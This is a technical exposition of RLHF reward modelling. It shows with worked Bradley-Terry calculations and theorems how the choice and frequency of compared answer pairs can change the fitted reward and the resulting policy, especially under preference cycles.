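# How the choice of compared pairs changes a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood

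## How comparisons become a reward and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward function. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace its modern form to work from 2011 on inferring an objective from qualitative feedback, such as a person's choice between two behaviours. In current language models, RLHF is one part of post-training, the stages that follow initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to respond in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for qualities that a program can't easily check, such as tone and helpfulness.

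The feedback usually comes as comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A statistical fit turns many of these choices into one number per answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high numbers. The fit reproduces people's preferences exactly only if those preferences obey a particular formula. Otherwise, the numbers depend on which pairs of answers the annotators compared and how often, and leaving out a single pair can change which answer the trained model favours.

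*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and much-copied version of the pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them to get a starting model. The contractors then ranked sets of model outputs for about 33,000 training prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network on these rankings to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the starting model so that the second network would give its outputs high scores. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

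Most of the outputs in those comparisons came from models fine-tuned on the written examples, and some from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Which answers were compared therefore depended on which models the team sampled from. Developers also often split a ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons.

### From choices to scores

The second network is the reward model: a function that gives each answer to a prompt a single number, its score or reward. To build one, developers commonly take a language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number. No annotator supplies the number itself. Training therefore needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which, according to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo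 introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. Write P(A ≻ B) for the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) for the score of A. The Bradley-Terry assumption is

P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The gap is the logarithm of the odds. If annotators prefer A three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and the gap is log 3, about 1.10.

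Maximum likelihood picks the scores under which the recorded choices would have been most probable. If each record consists of a prompt x, a winning answer y⁺ and a losing answer y⁻, the log-likelihood is

ℓ(r) = Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

with the sum running over all the comparisons in the dataset. A comparison whose winner sits 2 points above the loser contributes −0.13. If the winner sits 2 points below, the contribution is −2.13, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

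Suppose A and B are the only pair compared, and A wins k of n comparisons. Let the gap d be A's score minus B's. The log-likelihood is k log σ(d) + (n − k) log σ(−d), and its derivative is zero exactly when σ(d) = k/n, so the fitted gap reproduces the observed share of wins. With several overlapping pairs, the fit may not reproduce every pair's observed share, because each score enters several gaps.

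The likelihood depends only on the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, includes a proof that the added constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So if an answer to one prompt scores 4 and an answer to another scores 2, we can't tell from the scores which is better. The text therefore recommends judging a reward model by its predictions on held-out comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. Statisticians usually remove the free constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero.

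Single scores also force a transitive order. If r(A) is above r(B) and r(B) is above r(C), then r(A) is above r(C), because numbers are like that. The restriction goes further than the order, since gaps add up:

r(A) − r(C) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)).

Suppose 75% of annotators prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C. In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the score gaps multiplies the odds, 3 × 3 = 9, so 90% must prefer A to C. If the true figure is 80%, no scores fit all three percentages, even though the majorities agree on the order. Fang and colleagues describe this restriction by counting free numbers. Among n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 separate preference probabilities, but the model has n − 1 adjustable scores once the constant is removed. For ten answers, that is 45 probabilities and 9 scores.

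### From scores to a policy

A policy is the language model regarded as a rule that gives every possible answer to a prompt a probability. The last stage of RLHF changes the policy so that its expected reward goes up, minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, the model from which this stage starts. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, write the quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts, as

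expected reward under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference policy and τ is the penalty strength. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different.

The maximum has a closed form, and a small perturbation argument gives it. Move a sliver of probability from answer B to answer A. The expected reward rises in proportion to r(A) − r(B), and the penalty rises in proportion to τ times the difference between log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) and log(π(B)/π_ref(B)). At the best policy the gain and the cost balance for every pair of answers, which means

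π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ).

For two answers the constant of proportionality cancels, and so does any constant added to the rewards:

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

So a score gap multiplies the reference policy's odds by exp(gap/τ). In the table, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and the reward model fits the annotators' preference between them exactly.

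| Annotators preferring A | Score gap | Policy's probability of A, τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 75% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With τ = 1, the policy copies the annotators' split. With a weak penalty, a 51–49 split becomes near-certainty, and a fitted gap of −0.04 instead of +0.04 would lower the probability of A from 98% to 2%. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) also conclude from the formula, which they write with the inverse of τ, that errors that look minor in the reward can become large in the policy. Weak penalties occur in practice. Pásztor and colleagues tried strengths of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 when they compared methods for fine-tuning a small language model, including a standard RLHF method, and 0.001 did best.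 However, the closed form describes the optimum over all conceivable policies, and a real network may not reach it in a limited number of training steps.

### Preferences that no scores reproduce

From here on, the preference probability P(A ≻ B) is the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers answer A to answer B. It can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even if every annotator is certain, because annotators can disagree with each other. Misspecification means that no set of scores reproduces the true preference probabilities.

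Disagreement among annotators can easily make the Bradley-Terry model misspecified. Suppose half the annotators follow the model and prefer A to B and B to C 90% of the time, and hence A to C about 99% of the time, while the other half toss a coin. Each half fits the model on its own. Together, the annotators prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and A to C 74% of the time, but a Bradley-Terry model that matches the first two figures would put the third at 84%.

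A preference cycle is the drastic case: a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. Nobody has to be confused for this to happen. Take three annotators with these rankings, an example that Pásztor and colleagues use and that goes back to Condorcet in 1785:

| Annotator | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

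Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each of these preferences has probability two thirds, so each reward gap should be log 2, or 0.69. But the gaps around a closed loop must sum to zero, and these sum to 2.08. No answer is a Condorcet winner, meaning an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. If different shares of a population hold the three rankings, the cycle still appears whenever each share is below one half.

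One person's preferences can also form a cycle. Someone might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists this separately from disagreement between annotators and says it happens when different attributes dominate different comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes both causes of cycles and traces the observation about multiple attributes to May in 1954.

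### Three effects of the choice of pairs

The comparison distribution is the share of comparisons in the training data that involve each pair of answers, whichever answer wins. If a dataset holds 60 comparisons of A with B, 40 of B with C and none of A with C, the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%. The comparison graph has a point for each answer and a line joining each pair that annotators compared, however often they compared it. For this dataset, the graph is a path from A through B to C.

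The first effect is that the best-fitting reward itself moves. The best-fitting reward means the scores that maximum likelihood reaches with unlimited data from a given comparison distribution. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that these scores minimise a weighted sum of misfits,

Σ w(A, B) · KL(P(A ≻ B) ‖ σ(r(A) − r(B))),

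where w(A, B) is the pair's share of the comparison distribution and the divergence, now between two yes-or-no probabilities, is zero only when they agree. If some set of scores brings every misfit to zero, the weights are irrelevant on the compared pairs. Under misspecification no scores can do that for all pairs, so a better fit on one pair may have to come at the expense of another, and the weights determine the compromise. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has a theorem to this effect: when the Bradley-Terry model cannot capture the preferences, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the best reward depends on the policy that supplies the compared answers.

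In the earlier example, 75% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 80% prefer A to C. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted model matches both pairs exactly but predicts that 90% prefer A to C. If they compare only A with B and A with C, the model matches odds of 3 to 1 and 4 to 1. These imply odds of 4 to 3 for B over C, so the model predicts that 57% prefer B to C, when 75% do. The annotators are the same in both cases and the data are unlimited, so the difference comes from the choice of pairs. Both fits rank the answers in the same order, but when preferences form a cycle, leaving out a different pair can change which answer ranks first, as Pásztor and colleagues point out.

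A separate problem is that the comparisons may leave some score differences undetermined, even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and C with D. Raising the scores of C and D by the same amount leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons cannot settle whether A is better than C. A missing pair does not by itself cause this. If annotators compare A with B and B with C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the two compared gaps, and that sum is correct if the model holds. Differences are undetermined when the comparison graph splits into disconnected pieces. A neural network still outputs a score for every answer, because its parameters are shared across answers, but the gap between the pieces then comes from how the network generalises rather than from any annotator's choice between them.

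Finally, estimates are noisy when data are finite. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, the estimated gap is 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.20. If A wins 6 of 10, the estimate is the same but the standard error is 0.65, larger than the gap. The way comparisons are spread over pairs therefore affects which gaps are estimated precisely. According to Pukdee and colleagues, precision depends on how lopsided the preferences are and on connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs determine score differences between all answers that matter. If an answer wins every comparison it appears in, the likelihood keeps rising as its score rises, so a fit with one free score per answer has no finite estimate for that score. More comparisons of the same pairs reduce the noise, but they don't help estimate a gap between disconnected pieces. Under misspecification, they only bring the estimate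 closer to a best-fitting reward that still depends on the comparison distribution.

Replacing the annotators changes the preference probabilities themselves, whereas the three effects arise with those probabilities held fixed. Ouyang and colleagues stated that their procedure aligned InstructGPT to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers. In a preliminary test, contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This result is evidence about whether one group's preferences carry over to another, but it doesn't show whether giving the original 40 contractors different pairs would have produced a different reward. That question would remain even if every user were surveyed, because someone would still have to choose which answers to compare.

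In real datasets the two can be hard to separate, because different annotators often label different pairs. If only annotator 1 in the cycle above had compared A with C, the data would show unanimous support for A on that pair, and the cycle would disappear even though the annotators' preferences were unchanged.

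## An exact calculation with three answers

The preference cycle among three equal groups of annotators is small enough to solve by hand. Pásztor and colleagues use it to compare RLHF with two game-theoretic alternatives, but they don't calculate any scores. Calculating them confirms that the missing pair determines which answer ranks first, and shows that how often each pair is compared also matters, even when no pair is missing.

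The three groups again rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B from best to worst, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each answer has its own free score, and the data are unlimited, so there is no sampling noise. Only the comparison distribution changes between cases.

### Leaving out one pair

Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Each majority calls for a gap of log 2, so if A sits that far above B and B that far above C, the model reproduces both pairs exactly, and no other gaps do. With C's score set to zero,

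r(A) = 2 log 2 ≈ 1.39, r(B) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, r(C) = 0.

How the comparisons are split between the two pairs makes no difference here, because the model fits both exactly. But the scores also imply a preference between A and C, which nobody compared. Their scores differ by 2 log 2, which gives odds of 4 to 1, so the model predicts that 80% of annotators prefer A to C, when 33% actually do.

The other two omissions work the same way:

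| Pair left out | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and C | 1.39 | 0.69 | 0 | 80% prefer A to C | 33% |
| A and B | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69 | 80% prefer B to A | 33% |
| B and C | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 | 80% prefer C to B | 33% |
| None, all equally frequent | 0 | 0 | 0 | | |

Each answer in the cycle beats one of the other two by majority and loses to the other. An answer gets the highest reward when the dataset leaves out the comparison it would lose. For example, A loses only to C, so A gets the highest reward when nobody compares A with C.

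The tie in the last row follows from a property of the Bradley-Terry model that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) discuss in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Once the number of comparisons of each pair is fixed, the likelihood depends on the outcomes only through each item's total number of wins. With 30 comparisons per pair, A beats B 20 times and C 10 times, so it wins 30 of its 60 comparisons, as do B and C. The totals would be the same if every majority were reversed or if the annotators had split 15–15 on every pair. The fitted scores are therefore identical for a strong cycle, its reverse and complete indifference.

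Pásztor and colleagues make a slip in explaining the first omission. They write that A beats B and B beats C "for all annotators", but their own table gives only majorities, since the second group prefers B to A and the third prefers C to B. If all annotators had consistent rankings with A above B and B above C, they would all put A above C too. A really would be the best answer, and leaving out the third pair would not change the order. There would also be no finite scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) restates a condition that Ford proved in 1957. Finite scores exist unless the items can be divided into two sets, one of which won every comparison with the other. Unanimous annotators would produce such a division. With majorities of two thirds, the gaps between scores are finite, A does come top, and the paper's conclusion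 still holds.

Leaving out a pair ranks the loser of that pair first even if the groups differ in size, as long as each holds less than half of the annotators. Suppose the groups make up 45%, 45% and 10% of the annotators, in the order above. Then 55% prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, B comes first with a score of 0.99, A second with 0.49 and C last with 0. When they never compare B with C, C comes first, A second and B last. The model then predicts that 60% prefer C to B, but only 10% do.

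### From the three scores to a policy

In the earlier case with equal groups and no A–C comparisons, if the reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the optimal policy weights the answers by exp(r/τ). At τ = 1, the weights are 4, 2 and 1.

| Penalty strength τ | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 19% | 5% |
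| 0.1 | 99.9% | 0.1% | about one in a million |

Pásztor and colleagues set the penalty to zero in this example, so the policy always answers A, no matter how many times a user asks. A is the best answer for the first group of annotators and the worst for the second. If the dataset had lacked A–B comparisons instead, the policy would always answer B, which is best for the second group and worst for the third.

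Training also looks more successful than it is. According to the fitted scores, annotators should prefer A to an answer drawn from the reference policy 66% of the time. This is the average of 50% against A itself, 67% against B and 80% against C. The true rate is 50%, because annotators actually prefer A to C only 33% of the time. B and C also have true averages of 50%, so no policy can beat the reference policy more than half the time. The expected reward nevertheless doubles from 0.69 to 1.39 when the policy moves from the reference to always answering A.

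### Comparing one pair more or less often

Omitting a pair is the extreme case of an uneven comparison distribution. To analyze less extreme cases, we need the condition that the best-fitting scores satisfy when they can't match every pair's observed win rate. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to an answer's score is that answer's observed wins minus the wins the model predicts for it in the same comparisons. At the maximum, this derivative is zero, so every answer's observed wins equal its predicted wins.

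Write w_AB, w_BC and w_CA for the pairs' shares of the comparison distribution, and q_AB, q_BC and q_CA for the fitted probabilities that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Answer A wins 2/3 of its comparisons with B and 1/3 of those with C, so the condition for A is

w_AB · 2/3 + w_CA · 1/3 = w_AB · q_AB + w_CA · (1 − q_CA).

Collecting the terms for each pair gives w_AB(2/3 − q_AB) = w_CA(2/3 − q_CA). The condition for B links A–B with B–C in the same way, and together they give

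w_AB(2/3 − q_AB) = w_BC(2/3 − q_BC) = w_CA(2/3 − q_CA).

So every pair round the cycle has the same product of comparison frequency and misfit (the true probability minus the fitted probability). The fit can only distribute the misfit among the pairs, and the largest share falls on the pair that annotators compare least often.

Now let annotators compare A with B and B with C equally often, and A with C at f times that frequency. The first equality then forces the step from A down to B to equal the step from B down to C. Call this step s. C's score minus A's is −2s, and one equation remains:

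2/3 − σ(s) = f · (2/3 − σ(−2s)).

Solving it numerically gives the following scores, and policies for a penalty strength of 0.1 and the same uniform reference:

| Frequency f of A–C comparisons | A's lead over B | A's lead over C | Policy's probabilities of A, B and C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 99.9%, 0.1%, under 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 99.4%, 0.6%, under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 82%, 15%, 3% |
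| 1 | 0 | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.27 | 5%, 20%, 75% |

When A–C comparisons are one tenth as frequent as those of either other pair, A's score is still more than 1 above C's, even though C wins two thirds of the comparisons between them. The model predicts that 63% prefer A to B, which is 4 percentage points too low, and that 26% prefer C to A, which is 40 percentage points too low. The error on the rare pair is ten times as large, as the condition requires. Collecting a few comparisons of a neglected pair therefore does little to correct the scores.

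When A and C are compared twice as often as each of the other pairs, the fitted order is C, B, A, with steps of 0.13. This order contradicts two of the three majorities. The model predicts that 47% prefer A to B and 47% prefer B to C, when the true figure for both is 67%. It puts both pairs in the wrong order even though they make up half of the dataset, because C must score above A and B has to fall between them.

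*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) gives an older example of the same effect, in which one side of each pair always wins instead of winning a majority of the time. Its three players always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. If paper meets rock and scissors equally often, but rock and scissors meet each other more often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks rock top. Every player wins against someone, so the scores are finite. If rock and scissors meet twice as often as the other pairs, setting the true probabilities to 1 in the condition above gives steps of 0.42 instead of 0.13.

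An approximation makes the dependence on f easier to read. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that when all preference probabilities are close to one half, the best-fitting reward is approximately a weighted least-squares fit to the true log-odds, with the comparison frequencies as weights. For this cycle, the least-squares step is

s ≈ log 2 · (1 − f)/(1 + 2f).

The formula comes within 0.01 of every step in the table, even though a probability of 2/3 isn't especially close to one half. It also shows that the order reverses as f passes 1, from a small lead for A just below 1 to a small lead for C just above it.

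A weak penalty turns those small leads into large differences in behaviour. At f = 0.9, A leads B by 0.024, and at f = 1.1, A trails B by 0.021. With a penalty strength of 0.01, the first dataset produces a policy that answers A 91% of the time, and the second produces one that answers C 88% of the time. The annotators are the same in both cases, but one comparison goes from 10% less frequent than the others to 10% more frequent.

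The tie is just as sensitive to who the annotators are. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* gives another example of a three-answer cycle, in which three types of annotator are almost equally common. The reward-maximising policy always gives one answer if a particular type is slightly rarer than the other two, and always gives a different answer if that type is slightly more common. By contrast, when annotators never compare A with C, A comes top for any mix of annotators that leaves the other two majorities in place, so a slightly more representative group wouldn't change the result.

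### A control without misspecification

To check that misspecification causes these reversals, we can keep the first two preference probabilities and change only the third. Suppose 2/3 of annotators prefer A to B, 2/3 prefer B to C, and 4/5 prefer A to C. The odds are then 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Because 2 × 2 = 4, scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C reproduce all three probabilities.

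Hamilton and colleagues give an equivalent test that doesn't use scores. The probability that three independent comparisons come out as A over B, B over C and C over A must equal the probability of the reverse cycle. Both probabilities are 4/45 in the control, but they are 8/27 and 1/27 in the original example. Xing proves more generally that, when the compared pairs connect all the answers, exact scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of compared pairs.

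Now leave out one pair at a time:

- Without A–C comparisons, the two gaps of log 2 add up to log 4, which is the true gap between A and C.
- Without A–B comparisons, the gap between A and B is log 4 minus log 2, which is again correct.
- Without B–C comparisons, the same subtraction gives the correct gap between B and C.

The scores are the same in all three cases, however often each pair is compared, because every term in the weighted sum of misfits from Pukdee and colleagues is zero. With finite data, omitting a pair would still make the estimated scores less precise, but it would not change the values they converge to.

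The control also produces exactly the same scores as the cycle did without A–C comparisons. The two populations differ only in their preferences between A and C, so a dataset that leaves out this pair looks the same whichever population supplied it. In one population 80% prefer A to C and in the other 33% do, but maximum likelihood predicts 80% for both. Collecting more comparisons of the other two pairs would not reveal the error, nor would a good fit on held-out examples of them, so annotators would have to compare A with C.

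### From the example to real data

The calculation proves that the choice of pairs can decide which answer the policy prefers, even with unlimited data and the same annotators. Some misfit is unavoidable, and the fit concentrates it on rarely compared pairs. This can happen without a cycle in the majority preferences. In an example from Xing, every majority agrees with a single order, and the fit still puts the second-best answer first.

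We would need data to know how often this happens in practice. The example is extreme in at least two ways. First, when annotators compare all pairs equally often, the cycle accounts for all of the variation in the log-odds, so score differences explain none of it. Second, each answer has its own score, whereas a neural network shares parameters across answers and prompts, so comparisons elsewhere in the dataset can increase or decrease the gap on a missing pair.

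Xing's analysis of votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the outputs of language models, gives some idea of how strong cycles are in real comparisons. Xing dropped ties and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. The part of the log-odds that no scores can reproduce made up 4.2% of the weighted sum of squares. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5% on average and would reach 4.2% less than 1% of the time. The votes therefore depart from the Bradley-Terry model, but not by much. The best-fitting scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed vote shares, and part of that loss is noise. In the three-answer cycle with equal frequencies, the loss is 0.082 bits, about 24 times as much.

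This makes the drastic reversals above look unlikely for most pairs in that dataset, though a small average misfit can still change which of two candidates with nearly equal scores ranks higher. The evidence for the excess is also somewhat fragile, because it fell just short of the usual 5% significance threshold when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The items were whole models, with votes pooled over many prompts and voters. Pooling can create a cycle that no single prompt has, or average out cycles that run in different directions on different prompts.

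The test also covers only pairs with at least 100 decisive votes, which excludes 422 of the 496 pairs that the 32 models form. If preferences on the excluded pairs contradict the fitted scores, the test can't detect it, for the same reason that the dataset without A–C comparisons doesn't show that most annotators prefer C to A.

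## What the general theorems prove

In the three-answer cycle, the scores depend on the comparison distribution because no scores fit all three pairs. General theorems extend this to any number of answers and to any preferences outside the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that some change in sampling shifts the scores, but they don't give the size of the shift or guarantee that a different answer ranks first. A related result covers comparisons in which both answers come from the same policy. It identifies the quantity that determines how the scores rank answers, and it lets us calculate when the top answer changes.

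### The loss as an average of misfits

Suppose a pair of answers makes up a share w of the comparisons, annotators prefer the first answer with probability p, and the reward model predicts q. The pair's contribution to the training loss, which is the negative log-likelihood per comparison, is

w · [−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)] = w · H(p) + w · KL(p ‖ q).

H(p) is the entropy of the annotators' choice, which is highest when they split evenly. This entropy doesn't depend on the scores, so training can reduce only the second term. Summing over pairs gives the weighted sum of misfits from Pukdee and colleagues. The derivation holds however the reward model computes its scores, so it covers neural networks as well as models with one free score per answer.

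Because of the entropy term, a developer can't tell from the loss alone how bad the misfit is. The loss is 0.693 per comparison both for the three-answer cycle with equal frequencies and for annotators who toss a coin on every pair, but only the cycle involves any misfit. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs an estimate of p that doesn't come from the fitted scores, for instance from several annotators judging the same pair.

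Pukdee and colleagues prove that if some scores bring every misfit to zero and the reward model can represent those scores, the best fit reproduces the true preference probabilities on the compared pairs. The guarantee doesn't cover pairs that were never compared, which is why, in the three-answer cycle without A–C comparisons, the model could fit the compared pairs perfectly and still be wrong about A and C.

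They also tested the misspecified case on synthetic data. They altered a set of Bradley-Terry preferences so that no scores could reproduce them but the best-fitting reward stayed the same. The root-mean-square error of the learned scores relative to that reward fell from 0.25 with 128 comparisons to 0.07 with 131,072. The predicted preference probabilities were still off by 6.6 percentage points on average, against 2.8 points for the unaltered preferences, because even the best-fitting reward could not reproduce the altered preferences.

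### Winners and losers drawn independently

Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition on the data that guarantees a Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose that, for each prompt, the winner comes from one distribution, p₊, and the loser independently from another, p₋. A developer could arrange this by having a good model write every winner and a bad model write every loser. The dataset then records "A beats B" with probability p₊(A)p₋(B) and "B beats A" with probability p₊(B)p₋(A), so the odds for A are

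[p₊(A)/p₋(A)] ÷ [p₊(B)/p₋(B)].

Each answer contributes one factor, so the scores r = log(p₊/p₋) reproduce every preference exactly. An answer that makes up 30% of winners (p₊) and 10% of losers (p₋) scores log 3, or about 1.10.

The converse is weaker. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, some dataset with independent winners and losers has the same preference probabilities, but winners and losers in the actual dataset may still be dependent. With only two distinct answers, for example, the winner determines the loser, so the two are completely dependent. Yet the model can fit any split of preferences that isn't unanimous with a single score gap. Dependence is therefore a reason to suspect that the model is misspecified, but it isn't proof.

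Pukdee and colleagues give the example of a winner that someone produced by editing the loser. To see how this can go wrong, suppose a team drafts answers A, B and C equally often, has an editor rewrite each draft, and records the rewrite as the winner. The editor's habits are as follows:

| Draft | Becomes A | Becomes B | Becomes C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| B | 2/3 | – | 1/3 |
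| C | 1/3 | 2/3 | – |

In the records, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two thirds of the time, which is the three-answer cycle again. Each answer makes up a third of the winners and a third of the losers, so every pair would have split 50–50 if the team had paired winners and losers independently. The cycle therefore comes entirely from the link between a draft and its rewrite. An editor who fixes the most obvious flaw in each draft could easily produce this pattern.

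The problem is that the procedure assigns the labels. If annotators instead compared each draft with its rewrite and chose the one they preferred, the labels would reflect the annotators' own preference probabilities, and the editing would affect only which pairs they saw.

### Dependence on the sampling policy

Developers more often sample both answers from a language model and let an annotator pick the winner. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* analyses the case where both answers are drawn independently from the same policy π. Two different answers A and B are then compared with frequency 2π(A)π(B). An answer's win rate against π is its average probability of being preferred to an answer drawn from π, where a comparison between identical answers counts as one half.

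At the best-fitting reward, the true and predicted win rates agree for every answer that π can produce:

Σ π(z) · P(A ≻ z) = Σ π(z) · σ(r(A) − r(z)),

where z runs over all answers, including A. This is the earlier balance between observed and predicted wins, divided by how often A appears. It doesn't require any individual pair to fit, because errors against different opponents can cancel.

Now suppose the fitted scores misstate the preference between some A and B. The paper proves that another policy, with the same set of possible answers, has a different best-fitting reward. The proof has four steps:

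1. Define a new policy π′ that gives answer B half the time and otherwise draws an answer from π.
2. A's true win rate against π′ is half its win rate against π plus half of P(A ≻ B). The old scores predict the same sum with their own two figures in place of the true ones.
3. The figures for π agree, by the condition above. The figures for B differ, by assumption, so the old scores predict the wrong win rate for A against π′.
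4. The best-fitting scores for π′ must predict that win rate correctly, so they can't be the old scores.

In the three-answer cycle with equal sampling, all scores are equal, and A's predicted and true win rates are both 50%. Under the new policy, B makes up two thirds of the answers and A and C one sixth each. A's true win rate rises to 58%, but the equal scores still predict 50%. After refitting, A has the highest score, 0.34 above B's.

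These steps show that the gap between A and at least one other answer changes. The paper's theorem is stronger, stating that the gap between A and B itself changes for some policy. This is true, but showing it takes a different π′. Suppose the new policy produces A and B with probability (1 − ε)/2 each and everything else with total probability ε. The win-rate condition for A then limits the misfit between A and B to 2ε/(1 − ε), which is about 2 percentage points when ε is 1%. As ε shrinks, the fitted preference between A and B approaches the true one, so it differs from the old, wrong value once ε is small enough.

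A developer can therefore make the reward nearly correct on any one pair by sampling almost nothing else, but the remaining misfit falls on other pairs. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a case like this with three answers, in which most comparisons involve the same two and only the third answer's reward is wrong.

The theorem guarantees that at least one other policy changes the reward, not that all of them do. For example, if a fourth answer D is added to the cycle and ties with each of the other three, all four scores are equal as long as A, B and C are equally common, whether D makes up 1% of the answers or 90%. Even when the scores change, their order can stay the same, as in the earlier example with preferences of 75%, 75% and 80%.

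The proof also assumes unlimited data and a score for each answer that can be set independently of the others, but a neural network can't set its scores independently. If its last layer is linear, a fully trained network balances observed and predicted wins for each feature in that layer, such as one that tracks length, rather than for each answer. If the network can't represent the right scores, its best fit can depend on how the pairs are sampled, even when annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

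The dependence extends beyond rewards for text. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) examines models that predict the outcome of an action and are trained on comparisons between candidate outcomes. The probabilities that minimise the expected loss depend on how the candidates were sampled, as well as on the true outcome probabilities and the rule for judging winners.

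### Rewards rank answers by win rate

The win-rate condition also determines the order of the scores. Define

G(t) = Σ π(z) · σ(t − r(z)),

which is the predicted win rate against π of an answer with score t. The condition says that A's true win rate equals G(r(A)), B's equals G(r(B)), and so on, with the same function G for every answer. Since G increases with t, the answer with the higher win rate always has the higher score. When both answers in each comparison come independently from one policy, the best-fitting reward ranks answers by their true win rate against that policy.

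The argument works because every answer faces the same mix of opponents. If a dataset compares a mediocre answer only with terrible ones, that answer can have a high win rate without a high score, because its score also depends on how weak its opponents are.

When the policy produces all answers equally often, the reward model ranks answers by Borda score, which is an answer's average probability of being preferred to each of the others. For annotators with complete rankings, this is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point from each voter for every candidate ranked below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that ordinary reward modelling averages over hidden context by Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the training data, such as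 who each annotator is.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem and proves it with every pair weighted equally. Summaries tend to omit this condition. For example, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RLHF without a penalty as the rule that always selects the answer with the highest Borda score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) more cautiously calls the aggregation "Borda-like". When the compared answers are sampled from one policy that produces some more often than others, each answer's opponents are weighted by how often the policy produces them, and the resulting order can differ from the Borda order.

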